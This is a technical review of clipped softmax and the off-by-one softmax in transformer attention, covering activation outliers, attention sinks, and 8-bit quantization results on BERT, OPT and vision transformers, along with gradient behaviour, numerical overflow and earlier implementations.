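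| $\gamma$ | Threshold relative to even attention | Perplexity | Infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 0 | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| −0.005 | 0.6 | 4.44 | 407 | 1,963 | 75.3 |
| −0.01 | 1.3 | 4.35 | 198 | 1,581 | 7.06 |
| −0.015 | 1.9 | 4.37 | 38.9 | 165 | 4.54 |
| −0.02 | 2.5 | 4.39 | 31.7 | 90 | 4.56 |
| −0.025 | 3.1 | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
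| −0.03 | 3.7 | 4.41 | 20.4 | 79 | 4.55 |
| −0.04 | 4.9 | 4.51 | 19.8 | 85 | 4.65 |

Quantization works well over a fairly wide range of γ, from −0.015 to −0.03. The largest improvements come around the point where the threshold for clipping weights to zero passes the weight of even attention, so that a head can output nothing by spreading its attention evenly. That may be a coincidence, since the vision transformer improved with a lower threshold. Perplexity before quantization was best at γ = −0.01, but W8A8 perplexity there was still 7.06, so choosing the best γ for quantization gives up a little of the improvement in unquantized perplexity. The useful range also depends on the length of the text.

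Clipping at one doesn't help. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\zeta = 1.03$, any weight above 0.97 becomes one, but the infinity norm was 741 and W8A8 perplexity was 1,469, about as bad as with standard softmax. With $\gamma = -0.03$, raising $\zeta$ from 1 to 1.03 changed W8A8 perplexity only from 4.55 to 4.56. The hypothesis predicts this, because the head has to suppress the small weights on other tokens, and rounding the sink's weight up to one doesn't remove them.

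### The vision transformer and its extra normalization step

In the main table for the vision transformer, W8A8 accuracy on ImageNet rises from 69.24% to 79.77% with clipping. Full-precision accuracy rises slightly, from 80.75% to 80.89%, and the infinity norm falls from 359 to 73.7. But the clipped model also has a layer normalization step that the baseline lacks.

A vision transformer begins with a patch embedding, which turns the pixels of each patch into a vector. Bondarenko and colleagues noticed that distinct outliers were already present after this step, before any attention layer, and tried adding a normalization step there. The appendix gives results with and without it:

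| Normalization after patch embedding | Softmax | Full-precision accuracy | Infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Standard | 80.75% | 359 | 1,018 | 69.24% |
| No | Clipped, $\gamma = -0.003$ | 80.24% | 69.3 | 25.6 | 78.71% |
| Yes | Standard | 80.98% | 81.1 | 24.5 | 79.62% |
| Yes | Clipped, $\gamma = -0.0001$ | 80.89% | 73.7 | 22.9 | 79.77% |
| Yes | Clipped, $\gamma = -0.003$ | 80.79% | 75.6 | 28.1 | 79.00% |

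The main table compares the first row with the fourth, and the extra normalization step alone accounts for about 10.4 of the 10.5 points between them. Clipping improves W8A8 accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points over the baseline with the same normalization step, less than the clipped model's standard deviation of 0.25. With that step in place, stronger clipping made W8A8 accuracy slightly worse.

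A large effect of clipping is even less plausible because $\gamma$ is only −0.0001. With 196 patches per image, this zeroes only weights of about 0.0001 or less and reduces a head's total weight by at most about 2%, so the function is almost ordinary softmax. In a shorter training run without the extra normalization, the same $\gamma$ gave an infinity norm of 380, compared with 426 for standard softmax, and a W8A8 accuracy of 64.0% instead of 71.3%, with a large spread between runs.

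Stronger clipping does help when the extra normalization is absent. With $\gamma = -0.003$, W8A8 accuracy rose from 69.2% to 78.7% and the infinity norm fell to about a fifth of its previous value, while full-precision accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The threshold here is about 0.003, below the 0.005 that each patch gets under even attention, so a head that attends evenly would still output something. Clipping can therefore reduce outliers even when heads can't output exactly zero by spreading their attention evenly.

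These results fit the four-step hypothesis less well than those on BERT. Outliers that appear before the first attention layer can't come from the feed-forward networks described in step 3. A modified version of the hypothesis might still hold, because training can also adjust the patch embedding, and later heads might use its outliers to recognize sink patches. Clipping alone reduces outliers, which suggests that softmax contributes to them. But an ordinary normalization step removes about as much of the problem, even though every head's weights still sum to one.

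Hu and colleagues found an even smaller benefit when they trained a vision transformer of the same size. Clipping raised W8A8 accuracy from 74.9% to 75.2% and lowered the infinity norm from 272 to 258, while full-precision accuracy fell from 76.8% to 76.6%. Without clipping, quantization lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, so there was little to gain.

Other vision models lose much more accuracy when quantized, so they have more to gain from removing outliers. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) examined widely used models that turn images into vectors for other systems. In DINOv2, 8-bit quantization lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 19.2%, and quantizing the outlier tokens separately raised it to 76.6%. SigLIP2 fell from 78.5% to 26.0% and recovered to 74.5%. Results from a small vision transformer that loses only a few points are therefore weak evidence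 of how clipping would affect models like these.

### The dispute over zero gradients

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, praised the outlier analysis by Bondarenko and colleagues but advised readers to ignore clipped softmax because of its "wheel-spinning zero gradient". The concern is that a clipped weight gives no direct training signal about whether the token would be useful. If all of a head's weights are zero, small changes to its logits have no effect, and the head might keep outputting nothing permanently. Miller's own proposal, the off-by-one softmax, always has a non-zero gradient. *Softpick* (2025) similarly cites softmax's dense gradient as one reason for its stable training.

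Bondarenko and colleagues see the constant gradient as part of the problem. Clipping stops the gradient once a weight reaches zero, but in a sense it also strengthens the gradient just above the threshold. *Up or Down?* recommends the stretched and clipped sigmoid because its slope does not vanish as its output approaches 0 or 1. Likewise, with BERT's settings, the derivative of a weight with respect to its own logit is still about 0.024 just above the threshold, whereas an ordinary softmax weight of 0.0001 has a derivative of about 0.0001. Training can therefore push an unwanted weight to zero fairly quickly.

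An untrained network should be the hardest case for clipping. Its logits are usually close to zero, which makes attention nearly even, so with $\gamma = -0.025$ almost every weight in BERT would start below the threshold. The clipped BERT still reached a slightly better perplexity than the standard one, so heads can apparently recover. This is probably because each head uses the same query and key matrices for every token in every text, so a few weights above the threshold can change its behavior everywhere. Changes in the rest of the network also alter the vectors the head receives.

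Miller's concern may still apply to stronger clipping. At $\gamma = -0.04$, BERT's perplexity before quantization was 4.51, slightly worse than with standard softmax. At $\gamma = -0.03$, the vision transformer's accuracy in the shorter training run fell from 78.8% to 70.3%. These results could be worse because some heads stopped learning, or because clipping limits how broadly a head can average. At $\gamma = -0.03$, a head can draw on at most 34 of the 196 patches at once. Training with the same clipping but letting gradients pass through the clipped weights would separate the two explanations.

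## Why clipped softmax struggles with causal models and changing lengths

Clipped softmax suits BERT partly because every token attends to the whole text and every training sequence has the same length, so a single threshold can work for all tokens. In a causal model, the first token attends to one token and the 500th attends to 500. A threshold that zeroes out a head's diffuse attention at one position may be far too low or too high at another.

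### The failure on OPT-125M

Bondarenko and colleagues also trained OPT-125M, the smallest of Meta's causal OPT models, on the same books and Wikipedia text in sequences of 512 tokens. With $\gamma = -12/512$, clipping raised perplexity from 15.84 to 16.29 before quantization and from 21.2 to 37.2 after W8A8 quantization. The infinity norm fell from 340 to 63, but kurtosis rose from 1,778 to 19,728. They had no explanation for this. Gated attention, the other method in their paper, gave a W8A8 perplexity of 16.0 on OPT-125M, so the problem seems to be clipping rather than the model.

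But the clipped model differs from the baseline in a second way. For the clipped runs, Bondarenko and colleagues also applied weight decay to the learned scale factors in layer normalization, which OPT training normally leaves out. They had found in early experiments on a smaller OPT model that this strongly reduces outliers. The appendix includes a standard model with the same weight decay, along with weaker clipping:

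| Softmax | Weight decay on scale factors | Perplexity | Infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 | 21.2 |
| Standard | Yes | 15.96 | 87.7 | 2,080 | 39.5 |
| Clipped, $\gamma = -1/512$ | Yes | 15.99 | 106 | 5,764 | 185 |
| Clipped, $\gamma = -2/512$ | Yes | 15.90 | 102 | 11,290 | 60.9 |
| Clipped, $\gamma = -4/512$ | Yes | 15.86 | 83.1 | 17,174 | 84.6 |
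| Clipped, $\gamma = -8/512$ | Yes | 16.13 | 61.5 | 19,204 | 42.6 |
| Clipped, $\gamma = -12/512$ | Yes | 16.29 | 63.2 | 19,728 | 37.2 |

The second row shows that weight decay alone accounts for most of the drop in the infinity norm and for all of the extra damage from quantization. Compared with the matched baseline, the strongest clipping made no clear difference to W8A8 perplexity, given that the baseline's 39.5 has a standard deviation of 16.6. But clipping raised kurtosis more than ninefold and, at the two strongest settings, made the unquantized model worse.

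Hu and colleagues got a slightly better result when they trained OPT-125M themselves. Clipping raised perplexity from 15.97 to 16.04, but it lowered the infinity norm from 92.8 to 43.8 and W8A8 perplexity from 42.0 to 30.8. Their standard model resembles the baseline with weight decay much more than the one without, so they may have used weight decay too. But quantization still nearly doubled the clipped model's perplexity, whereas in BERT it added only about 0.1.

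### One threshold for 512 positions

Bondarenko and colleagues suggested setting $\gamma = -\alpha/T$, where $T$ is the sequence length, because the average attention weight is $1/T$. In their tests on a six-layer BERT with lengths from 32 to 256, values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 4 reduced outliers at every length without raising perplexity much. The main BERT setting corresponds to $\alpha = 3.2$ and the OPT setting to $\alpha = 12$.

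In a causal model, a head at position $t$ has only $t$ tokens to read, so even attention gives each of them $1/t$. With $\gamma = -12/512$ and $\zeta = 1$, clipping zeroes weights up to 12/524, or about 0.023, at every position. The total weight of an evenly attending head is then

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{12}{512}(t-1)\right)$$

| Position | Weight per token under even attention | Threshold relative to even attention | Total weight after clipping |
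|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 43 | 0.0233 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 44 | 0.0227 | 1.01 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.0078 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.0020 | 11.7 | 0 |

A head that spreads its attention evenly outputs nothing only from the 44th position on. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is always one and, as in Ran-Milo's proof, the head's output there can be close to zero only if that token's value vector is. Every later position can then use that token as a sink, so there is still a reason for sinks to form during training.

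Late positions have the opposite problem. At position 512, the threshold is almost 12 times the weight of even attention, and a head can draw on at most 43 tokens. In BERT, quantization worked well with thresholds of 1.9 to 3.7 times that weight. OPT's threshold is in that range only from about position 83 to position 162, less than a sixth of the sequence. This probably explains why strong clipping raised perplexity. With $\gamma = -4/512$, a head can draw on up to 128 tokens, and that setting had the best perplexity of the clipped models.

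The rise in kurtosis may partly be a side effect of silence. Suppose a share $p$ of the values in a tensor have mean zero and kurtosis $k$, and all other values are exactly zero. The kurtosis of the whole tensor is

$$\frac{p\,\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\left(p\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]\right)^2} = \frac{k}{p}$$

Kurtosis rises tenfold if only a tenth of the values stay non-zero, even though no value has grown. Clipping in OPT makes this pattern more likely, with full outputs at the first few positions and zeros at many later ones. Bondarenko and colleagues measured kurtosis on the outputs of attention layers. Hu and colleagues instead averaged it over all outputs in the transformer layers, and in their runs clipping lowered it from 23,342 to 9,731.

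None of this explains why OPT still quantizes so badly with clipped softmax. As in BERT, a head could keep its sink and give all other tokens a weight of exactly zero, and in OPT this takes a logit gap of only 3.75. The four-step hypothesis therefore predicts a clear reduction in outliers on OPT too, even if its heads never learn to output nothing by spreading their attention. But the infinity norm fell only from 87.7 to 63.2, and quantization was as damaging as before. Either training did not find this solution or OPT's quantization problem has another source.

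### BERT on shorter texts

Changing lengths cause trouble in BERT as well. Liao and Monz fine-tuned their BERT-base models on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The standard model averaged 81.7 and the clipped one 68.1, although the clipped model had the better perplexity after pretraining. Liao and Monz suspected sequence length, because the pretraining sequences all had 128 tokens and the texts in GLUE vary. To check, they measured how often each model predicts hidden words correctly in Wikipedia sequences of different lengths. The third column below gives the total weight of an evenly attending head in the clipped model, calculated from $\gamma = -3.2/T$ with $T$ fixed at the training length:

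| Model and training length | Test length | Total weight under even attention | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 128 | 32 | 0.23 | 59.4% | 57.0% |
| | 48 | 0 | 63.3% | 62.4% |
| | 64 | 0 | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| | 96 | 0 | 67.2% | 67.7% |
| | 128 | 0 | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| BERT-small, 256 | 32 | 0.61 | 52.6% | 48.0% |
| | 64 | 0.21 | 60.0% | 56.6% |
| | 128 | 0 | 64.1% | 63.6% |
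| | 256 | 0 | 66.2% | 66.3% |

Both kinds of model do worse on short texts, which offer less context, but the clipped models lose more accuracy. Clipping reduces accuracy most at lengths where a head can no longer output nothing by spreading its attention evenly, which means below 41 tokens in BERT-base and below 81 in BERT-small. At those lengths, heads that learned to output nothing this way would start to add unwanted content to the residual stream. The deficit at 48 tokens, just above BERT-base's threshold, is consistent with this explanation because real heads don't spread their attention perfectly evenly.

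Length probably doesn't fully explain the GLUE scores, though. The largest accuracy deficit for BERT-base is 2.4 points, while the GLUE average fell by 13.6. The losses also differ greatly between tasks with similar texts. SST-2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) both consist mostly of single short sentences, yet clipping lowered the SST-2 score from 93.1 to 90.8 and the CoLA score from 61.6 to 37.6. CoLA has far less training data, so its model has less opportunity to adapt. Miller's objection about zero gradients could be relevant, because fine-tuning on a small dataset may be too short to bring a silent head back into use.

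### Making the threshold follow the length

To make clipping work at different lengths, Liao and Monz proposed normalized clipped softmax. They start from the sum of the stretched weights before any clipping. Since the softmax weights $a_j$ sum to one,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T}\big[(\zeta-\gamma)a_j+\gamma\big] = \zeta + (T-1)\gamma$$

With a fixed $\gamma$, this sum changes with $T$. They therefore hold it at a constant $\beta$ and compute $\gamma$ from the length of each text:

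$$\zeta + (T-1)\gamma = \beta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma = -\frac{\zeta-\beta}{T-1}$$

The BERT experiments used $\zeta = 1$ and $\beta = -2.175$, which gives the old $\gamma$ of −0.025 at 128 tokens. That value of $\beta$ contradicts the reasoning behind the formula. $\beta$ equals the head's total weight only if clipping changes nothing, and clipped weights can't add up to −2.175 because they are never negative.

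The formula is still useful because it keeps the threshold at about three times the weight of even attention at any length. A head that spreads its attention evenly therefore outputs nothing, whether the text has 32 tokens or 128. The average GLUE score rose from 68.1 to 73.8, still well below the standard model's 81.7. Most of the improvement came from a few tasks. On STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, the correlation with human ratings rose from 41.8 to 68.5 (85.3 for the standard model), while the CoLA score rose only from 37.6 to 39.2.

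Accuracy at 32 tokens hardly improved, from 57.0% to 57.6% for BERT-base and from 48.0% to 48.3% for BERT-small. This counts against the idea that unwanted output from diffuse heads causes the deficit, because the variant should remove that output. The variant may have helped so little because raising the threshold also changes the heads that are meant to be active. If a head gives a nearby token a softmax weight of 0.1, the clipped weight is 0.078 with $\gamma = -0.025$, but only 0.008 with the $\gamma = -0.102$ that the variant uses for a text of 32 tokens. On short texts, a head trained at one length therefore has a threshold that is either too low to zero its output or high enough to erase moderate weights it needs.

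Liao and Monz also report that normalization makes quantization less sensitive to the pretraining length. They pretrained BERT-small on sequences of 256 tokens and got a W8A8 perplexity of 9.28 with the original clipping and 6.45 with the variant. But the length is constant within a pretraining run, and at 256 tokens the two formulas give almost the same $\gamma$, −0.01250 and −0.01245. The difference in perplexity is therefore more likely to be chance. Even at 128 tokens, where the two formulas are identical, the infinity norms were 48.6 and 29.1.

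### The normalized variant on OPT

For OPT, Liao and Monz let $T$ be the position of the current token, which addresses the mismatch between positions directly. They set $\zeta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, so that

$$\gamma_t = -\frac{0.1}{t-1}$$

The equation has no solution at the first position, where it would require 1 to equal 0.9, but this doesn't matter because a single token's weight is one anyway. At every later position, clipping zeroes only weights below about a tenth of what each token would get if attention were spread evenly. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a total weight of exactly 0.9, and no head can have a smaller total because clipping can only raise the sum.

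The result is close to ordinary softmax, and a head still needs a sink to output nothing. To give all other tokens a weight of zero at position 512, the sink needs a logit 8.4 above theirs, compared with 3.75 under the original clipping. With Liao and Monz's choice of $\beta = 0.9$, a head can no longer output nothing by spreading its attention diffusely, as clipping allowed in BERT. Applying $\beta = -2.175$ position by position would preserve this ability and better test whether the mismatch between positions caused the failure on OPT.

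The variant's measurements look like those of a slightly modified standard model. Perplexity was 15.86, the infinity norm 241, kurtosis 1,105 and W8A8 perplexity 18.3. Liao and Monz took the figures for standard and clipped softmax from Bondarenko and colleagues rather than retraining the models, so the 37.2 they list for clipped softmax includes the effect of weight decay. Compared with the standard model without weight decay, the variant lowered W8A8 perplexity from 21.2 to 18.3, a modest improvement at best given that the 21.2 has a standard deviation of 1.9.

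The result did not carry over to the larger OPT-350M, where W8A8 performance was significantly worse with the variant than with standard softmax. Liao and Monz concluded that their method suits BERT-like models and small causal ones, and noted that the infinity norm and kurtosis do not predict W8A8 results well in OPT. The matched baseline supports this, since weight decay cut the infinity norm to about a quarter while W8A8 perplexity nearly doubled.

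### Later tests on causal models

*Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability* (Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) tested clipped softmax for a different purpose, to keep training stable. If the learning rate is too high, attention logits can grow until the loss diverges. The paper trained a causal model with 830 million parameters on sequences of 4,096 tokens, at increasing learning rates. The standard model converged at 0.006 and diverged at 0.008. With clipped softmax ($\gamma = -0.03$, $\zeta = 1.03$), the model converged at 0.008 but diverged at 0.02. Halving all the logits worked equally well. Normalizing queries and keys let the model converge even at 0.04.

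The experiment also bears on the dispute over zero gradients, because the clipping was extremely strong for such long sequences. When a head spreads its attention evenly, clipping sets every weight to zero from the 36th position on. Almost all heads therefore probably output nothing at more than 99% of positions at the start of training, yet the model still learned. How well it learned is unclear, because Rybakov and colleagues measured perplexity at a normal learning rate only for methods that had converged at a learning rate of 0.04, and clipped softmax had not.

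The most recent results come from Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*. They converted existing causal models to an architecture with attention residuals and trained them for another 500 steps. In this design, a layer's input is no longer a running sum. It is a weighted mixture of the outputs of earlier layers, with weights from a second softmax. The conversion created large outliers, and clipped softmax was one of several remedies they compared:

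| Model | Version | Infinity norm | Perplexity | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Original | 4.7 | 9.12 | 9.51 |
| | Attention residuals | 84.4 | 8.98 | 30.19 |
| | Attention residuals, clipped | 14.2 | 9.05 | 10.26 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Original | 4.6 | 10.74 | 11.18 |
| | Attention residuals | 74.8 | 10.57 | 36.64 |
| | Attention residuals, clipped | 14.2 | 10.37 | 21.38 |

Clipping repaired most of the damage in LLaMA and about 60% of it in Qwen3. It also lowered the W8A8 perplexity of a third model, Phi-4, from 1,177 to 23.1. So clipped softmax can reduce outliers in a causal model, even one first trained with ordinary softmax. But the original LLaMA and Qwen3 both quantized better than their clipped versions, so there is little reason to expect clipping to help causal models without attention residuals. The original LLaMA's low infinity norm is also surprising, because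 Sun and colleagues found massive activations above 2,000 in LLaMA2-7B. Luo and colleagues may have measured different activations, so the original models might contain outliers that these figures don't include.

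## The off-by-one softmax: formula, properties and origin

The off-by-one softmax adds 1 to the denominator of softmax, which lets a head's total weight fall towards zero when all its logits are low. It has no threshold to match to the length of the text. Miller proposed it in a blog post on July 24, 2023.

### Miller's argument

Miller wanted models to be easier to compress so that they could run on small computers, and blamed softmax for the outliers that make compression harder. Softmax began in statistical mechanics, and economists later used it to model how people choose among options. It always forces a choice, which suits the last step of a language model, where the model has to pick a next token. This is a problem in an attention head, which has to annotate a token even when it has no information to add. Miller argued that having many heads makes the problem worse, because a specialized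 head more often has nothing to add.

The post is much briefer on how this produces outliers. Miller wrote that heads put heavy weights on commas and similar tokens, and that these weights become the outliers. But an attention weight can't exceed one, so a heavy weight isn't itself an outlier. To explain how heavy weights lead to outliers, Bondarenko and colleagues relied on a wide range of logits and the effect of normalization. Miller also cited them as finding that over 97% of outliers in large language models are at whitespace and punctuation, but their figure was for BERT and counted outliers at separators, periods and commas. The prediction therefore depends on the four-step hypothesis, and the post adds no new evidence for it.

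Miller was nevertheless "99.44% sure" that the change would fix the outliers. The number is probably a joke, since Ivory soap was long advertised as 99.44% pure. He reported no experiments and asked readers to train models and measure the kurtosis of the network's learned parameters and the infinity norm of its activations. The infinity norm tests his prediction directly. The kurtosis is less informative, because the outliers are activations, which can be extreme even when the parameters look ordinary.

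### An extra key with nothing to add

For a list of logits $x$, the formula is

$$\text{softmax}_1(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Since $e^0 = 1$, the added 1 is exactly what one more token with a logit of 0 would contribute. A key made up entirely of zeros has a logit of 0 with every query. If its value vector is zero too, the head's output is

$$\frac{e^{0}\cdot 0 + \sum_j e^{x_j} v_j}{e^{0} + \sum_j e^{x_j}} = \sum_j \text{softmax}_1(x)_j\, v_j$$

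The off-by-one softmax is ordinary softmax with a built-in sink that is always available and adds nothing to the output when attended to. Miller originally wanted to call the function "ghostmax" because of this extra entry. Economists use the same device to model a shopper who may buy nothing. They give that option a utility of zero, which adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator.

The equivalence makes it possible to test the idea without changing the attention code. Miller proposed putting a zero vector in front of every text, in a model whose layers add no bias terms or positional vectors. In a causal model the first token attends only to itself, so a zero vector stays zero through every layer, and its key and value are zero for every head. This wouldn't work in BERT, where the zero vector would attend evenly to all the other tokens and pick up an average of their values. Miller noted that the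 model would have to be retrained in either case.

### A gate that depends on the logits

The formula also factors into ordinary softmax and a single multiplier:

$$\text{softmax}_1(x)_i = \text{softmax}(x)_i \cdot \sigma\Big(\log \sum_j e^{x_j}\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The off-by-one softmax equals the ordinary softmax multiplied by $\sigma(\log T)$, where $T$ is the sum of the exponentials. This follows because $\sigma(\log T) = T/(1+T)$, and multiplying $e^{x_i}/T by that gives $e^{x_i}/(1+T)$. The multiplier is the head's total weight, and it gates the head's whole output without the extra parameters that gated attention needs.

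In the earlier example, "The old cat slept", the logits were 2, 1, 0 and −1. The table shows what happens when they all fall by the same amount:

| Subtracted from every logit | Softmax weights | Off-by-one weights | Off-by-one total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.59, 0.22, 0.08, 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.39, 0.14, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.046, 0.017, 0.006, 0.002 | 0.07 |
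| 10 | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | all below 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

The ratios between the weights are the same as with ordinary softmax, so "Old" still gets 37% of the weight of "The". The gate can turn down the whole head, but it can't remove one token and keep another, as clipping can. To read one token and ignore the rest, a head still needs a wide gap between that token's logit and the others.

What does change is the effect of adding the same constant $c$ to every logit. Ordinary softmax ignores it, whereas here

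$$\frac{e^{x_i+c}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j+c}} = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{-c}+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Shifting the logits is thus the same as replacing the 1 with another constant, which each head of gpt-oss learns directly.

Many transformers, including BERT, already have parameters that could produce such a shift. They add a learned bias vector $b$ to every key, which changes the logits of a query $q_i$ by $q_i \cdot b/\sqrt{d}$. This change is the same for every token the head reads, so the key bias has no effect with ordinary softmax. With the off-by-one softmax, it changes how much the head outputs. Because the change depends on the query, the head can output a lot at one token and almost nothing at the next. In a model without key biases, a component shared by all keys could have the same effect.

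In *Affine-Scaled Attention*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that the added term is the same for every input and doubt that it can stabilize attention across varied contexts. The total weight still varies with the logits, which partly answers this objection. The objection has more force against using the same queries and keys to determine both which tokens the head reads and how strongly it contributes. A separate gate can learn that strength independently.

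The gate also works at the first position of a causal model, where ordinary and clipped softmax always give a weight of one. The off-by-one softmax gives a weight of $\sigma(s_{11})$, which the head can bring close to zero without shrinking the token's value vector.

### Checking the limits and the gradient

Miller compared the new function with ordinary softmax by letting every logit go to minus infinity, and gave the resulting weights as 0 for the new function and $1/k$ for softmax over $k$ tokens. The 0 is right because every exponential vanishes while the denominator stays at 1 or more. The $1/k$ is right only if the gaps between the logits close as they fall. If the gaps stay the same, the softmax weights don't change, as in the table above. The post writes the limit as a series of separate limits, one logit after another. In that case each token in turn loses all its weight to those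 that remain, and the last one ends up with a weight of one. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because the softmax weights add up to one in all these cases.

The new function slightly shrinks the output in normal use, and the normalization after attention doesn't quite make up for this, although Miller wrote that it does. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (Richter and Wattenhofer, 2020) describes how BERT normalizes after adding the attention output to the residual stream. Normalization therefore rescales the sum, and a head whose output has shrunk by 8% still contributes 8% less relative to everything else. If normalization did restore each head's output to full size, it would also scale up the near-zero outputs that the new function is supposed to allow. Training can easily compensate for a small, constant shrinkage with slightly larger value vectors.

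The derivative of the off-by-one softmax has the same form as that of ordinary softmax and is never exactly zero, so a head that outputs almost nothing can always recover in principle. But the derivative shrinks along with the attention weight. With 128 tokens all at a logit of −8, each weight is about 0.0003, and so is its derivative with respect to its own logit. The training signal for such a head is therefore weak, although Adam partly compensates by dividing each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients.

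Step 4 of the outlier hypothesis also still applies, because the gradient never vanishes. To output nothing, a head has to push the logits of all real tokens as far below zero as it would otherwise raise a sink token's logit above theirs. Leaving 127 tokens with 1% of the weight takes a gap of 9.4 in either case. The off-by-one softmax removes the need for a real token to serve as the sink, but it doesn't narrow the range in step 2 or end the pressure to widen it. Outliers should therefore disappear only if they come from making a real token's key stand out.

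Heads may also fail to use the extra key. Richter and Wattenhofer note that logits are normally close to zero at the start of training. With 128 tokens, each token and the extra key then have a weight of about 1/129. Raising the first token's logit increases its weight at a rate of $128/129^2$, or about 0.008. Lowering all 128 logits together moves weight to the extra key at the same rate. The extra key has an advantage because its value vector is already zero, while training has to shrink the first token's. But the gradient doesn't otherwise favor the extra key, so a model could still use the first token as a sink, or use both.

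### The effect of longer texts

Because the added term is always 1 while every token adds its own exponential, the total weight depends on the number of tokens $n$ that the head can read. If they all have a logit of $-c$, then

$$\text{total weight} = \frac{n e^{-c}}{1 + n e^{-c}}$$

| Logit of every token | 128 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.992 | 0.9998 | 0.99999 |
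| −4 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.9995 |
| −8 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| −12 | 0.0008 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| −16 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

If every logit is −8, a head's total attention weight is close to 0 over 128 tokens, but over 100,000 tokens it is almost 1, the total under ordinary softmax. The total reaches one half at $e^8$, or about 3,000 tokens. To keep the total the same when the text grows from 128 to 100,000 tokens, the head would have to lower every logit by another 6.7. Ordinary attention sinks have the same weakness, since a sink token needs a higher logit in longer texts to have the same effect.

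The total weight may exaggerate the harm, because value vectors partly cancel when a head averages many of them. Richter and Wattenhofer used this effect to show that attention in an untrained transformer adds less context to each token as texts get longer. If the value vectors all have length 1 and point in independent random directions, the average of $n$ of them has length about $1/\sqrt{n}$. At a logit of −8, the output then has length about 0.0036 with 128 tokens and 0.0031 with 100,000, and stays below 0.01 in between.

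Real value vectors probably don't cancel so neatly. The residual-stream vectors of randomly chosen tokens tend to point the same way, so their value vectors may well share a component. Averaging preserves that component, and the head's output would grow from 4% to 97% of it. Later layers might learn to correct for this at the lengths they see in training, but they would have had no chance to learn the correction for much longer texts.

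### Computing it without overflow

Exponentials quickly become too large for a computer to represent. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic the limit is 65,504, so $e^{12}$ is already too big. Programs therefore subtract the largest logit, $m$, from all the others before taking exponentials. This leaves ordinary softmax unchanged, but with the off-by-one softmax the 1 has to change as well:

$$\text{softmax}_1(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i-m}}{e^{-m}+\sum_j e^{x_j-m}}$$

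An easy mistake is to leave the 1 in the denominator unchanged when subtracting the maximum logit. The largest exponential is then always 1, so the attention weights sum to at least one half, which defeats the purpose of adding the 1. For 128 tokens that each have a logit of −8, the weights would sum to 0.99 instead of 0.04.

The correct version can still overflow when all the logits are very negative, because $e^{-m}$ is then huge. Subtracting the larger of $m$ and 0 avoids this. If every logit is negative, this leaves the original formula unchanged, and none of its terms exceeds 1.

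onnxruntime's *Support Smooth Softmax in GroupQueryAttention*, a change to Microsoft's software for running trained models, includes both versions. The code for ordinary processors uses the safer one, and the code for graphics processors always subtracts $m$. The developers' reasons had nothing to do with outliers. They wanted training to be able to give different words different total weights, and they wanted a defined result when a mask hides every token from a head, as happens with the padding that fills out short texts. Ordinary softmax then divides zero by zero, but the off-by-one softmax gives a weight of zero to every token.

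The gate identity means a program can also run ordinary attention, take the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, and multiply the head's output by the sigmoid of that logarithm. Fast attention programs usually compute the logarithm anyway, so this adds little computation.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Software for the off-by-one softmax had existed for at least four years when Miller wrote that "no one has thought to try" the change. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has an option called `add_zero_attn` in its attention module. In the source code of version 1.1, the option appends a zero key and a zero value, then applies ordinary softmax to the longer list. It does this after the learned matrices and biases have produced the real keys and values, so no bias can alter the zeros, and the mask never hides the extra entry. The result is exactly the off-by-one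 softmax. Spisak (2019), in *PyTorch Adds New Dev Tools as it Hits Production Scale*, announced version 1.1 on May 1, 2019.

The same option is in Facebook's *Source code for fairseq.modules.multihead_attention*, part of a library for sequence models. Much of that code matches PyTorch's line for line, so the two probably have a common origin. Neither version explains what the option is for. The option is off by default, and PyTorch's current documentation describes it only as adding zeros to the keys and values.

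Google's *Flaxformer*, a library of transformer code mainly for language research, also includes a softmax with an extra logit fixed at zero. The option is there for compatibility with models that Google had trained earlier, which suggests that researchers there had already used the function in training. It predates the blog post, but its exact date is less certain than that of PyTorch's option.

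The complaint about forced attention also has a precedent in Richter and Wattenhofer's May 2020 argument that non-negative weights that sum to one confine a head's output to weighted averages of its value vectors. They believed they were the first to question softmax in self-attention explicitly. Their simplest example was exclusive or, a function of two binary inputs that is 1 when exactly one input is 1. If both inputs are 1, any average of them is 1, but the right answer is 0. This proof does not apply to the off-by-one softmax because its weights can both be close to zero.

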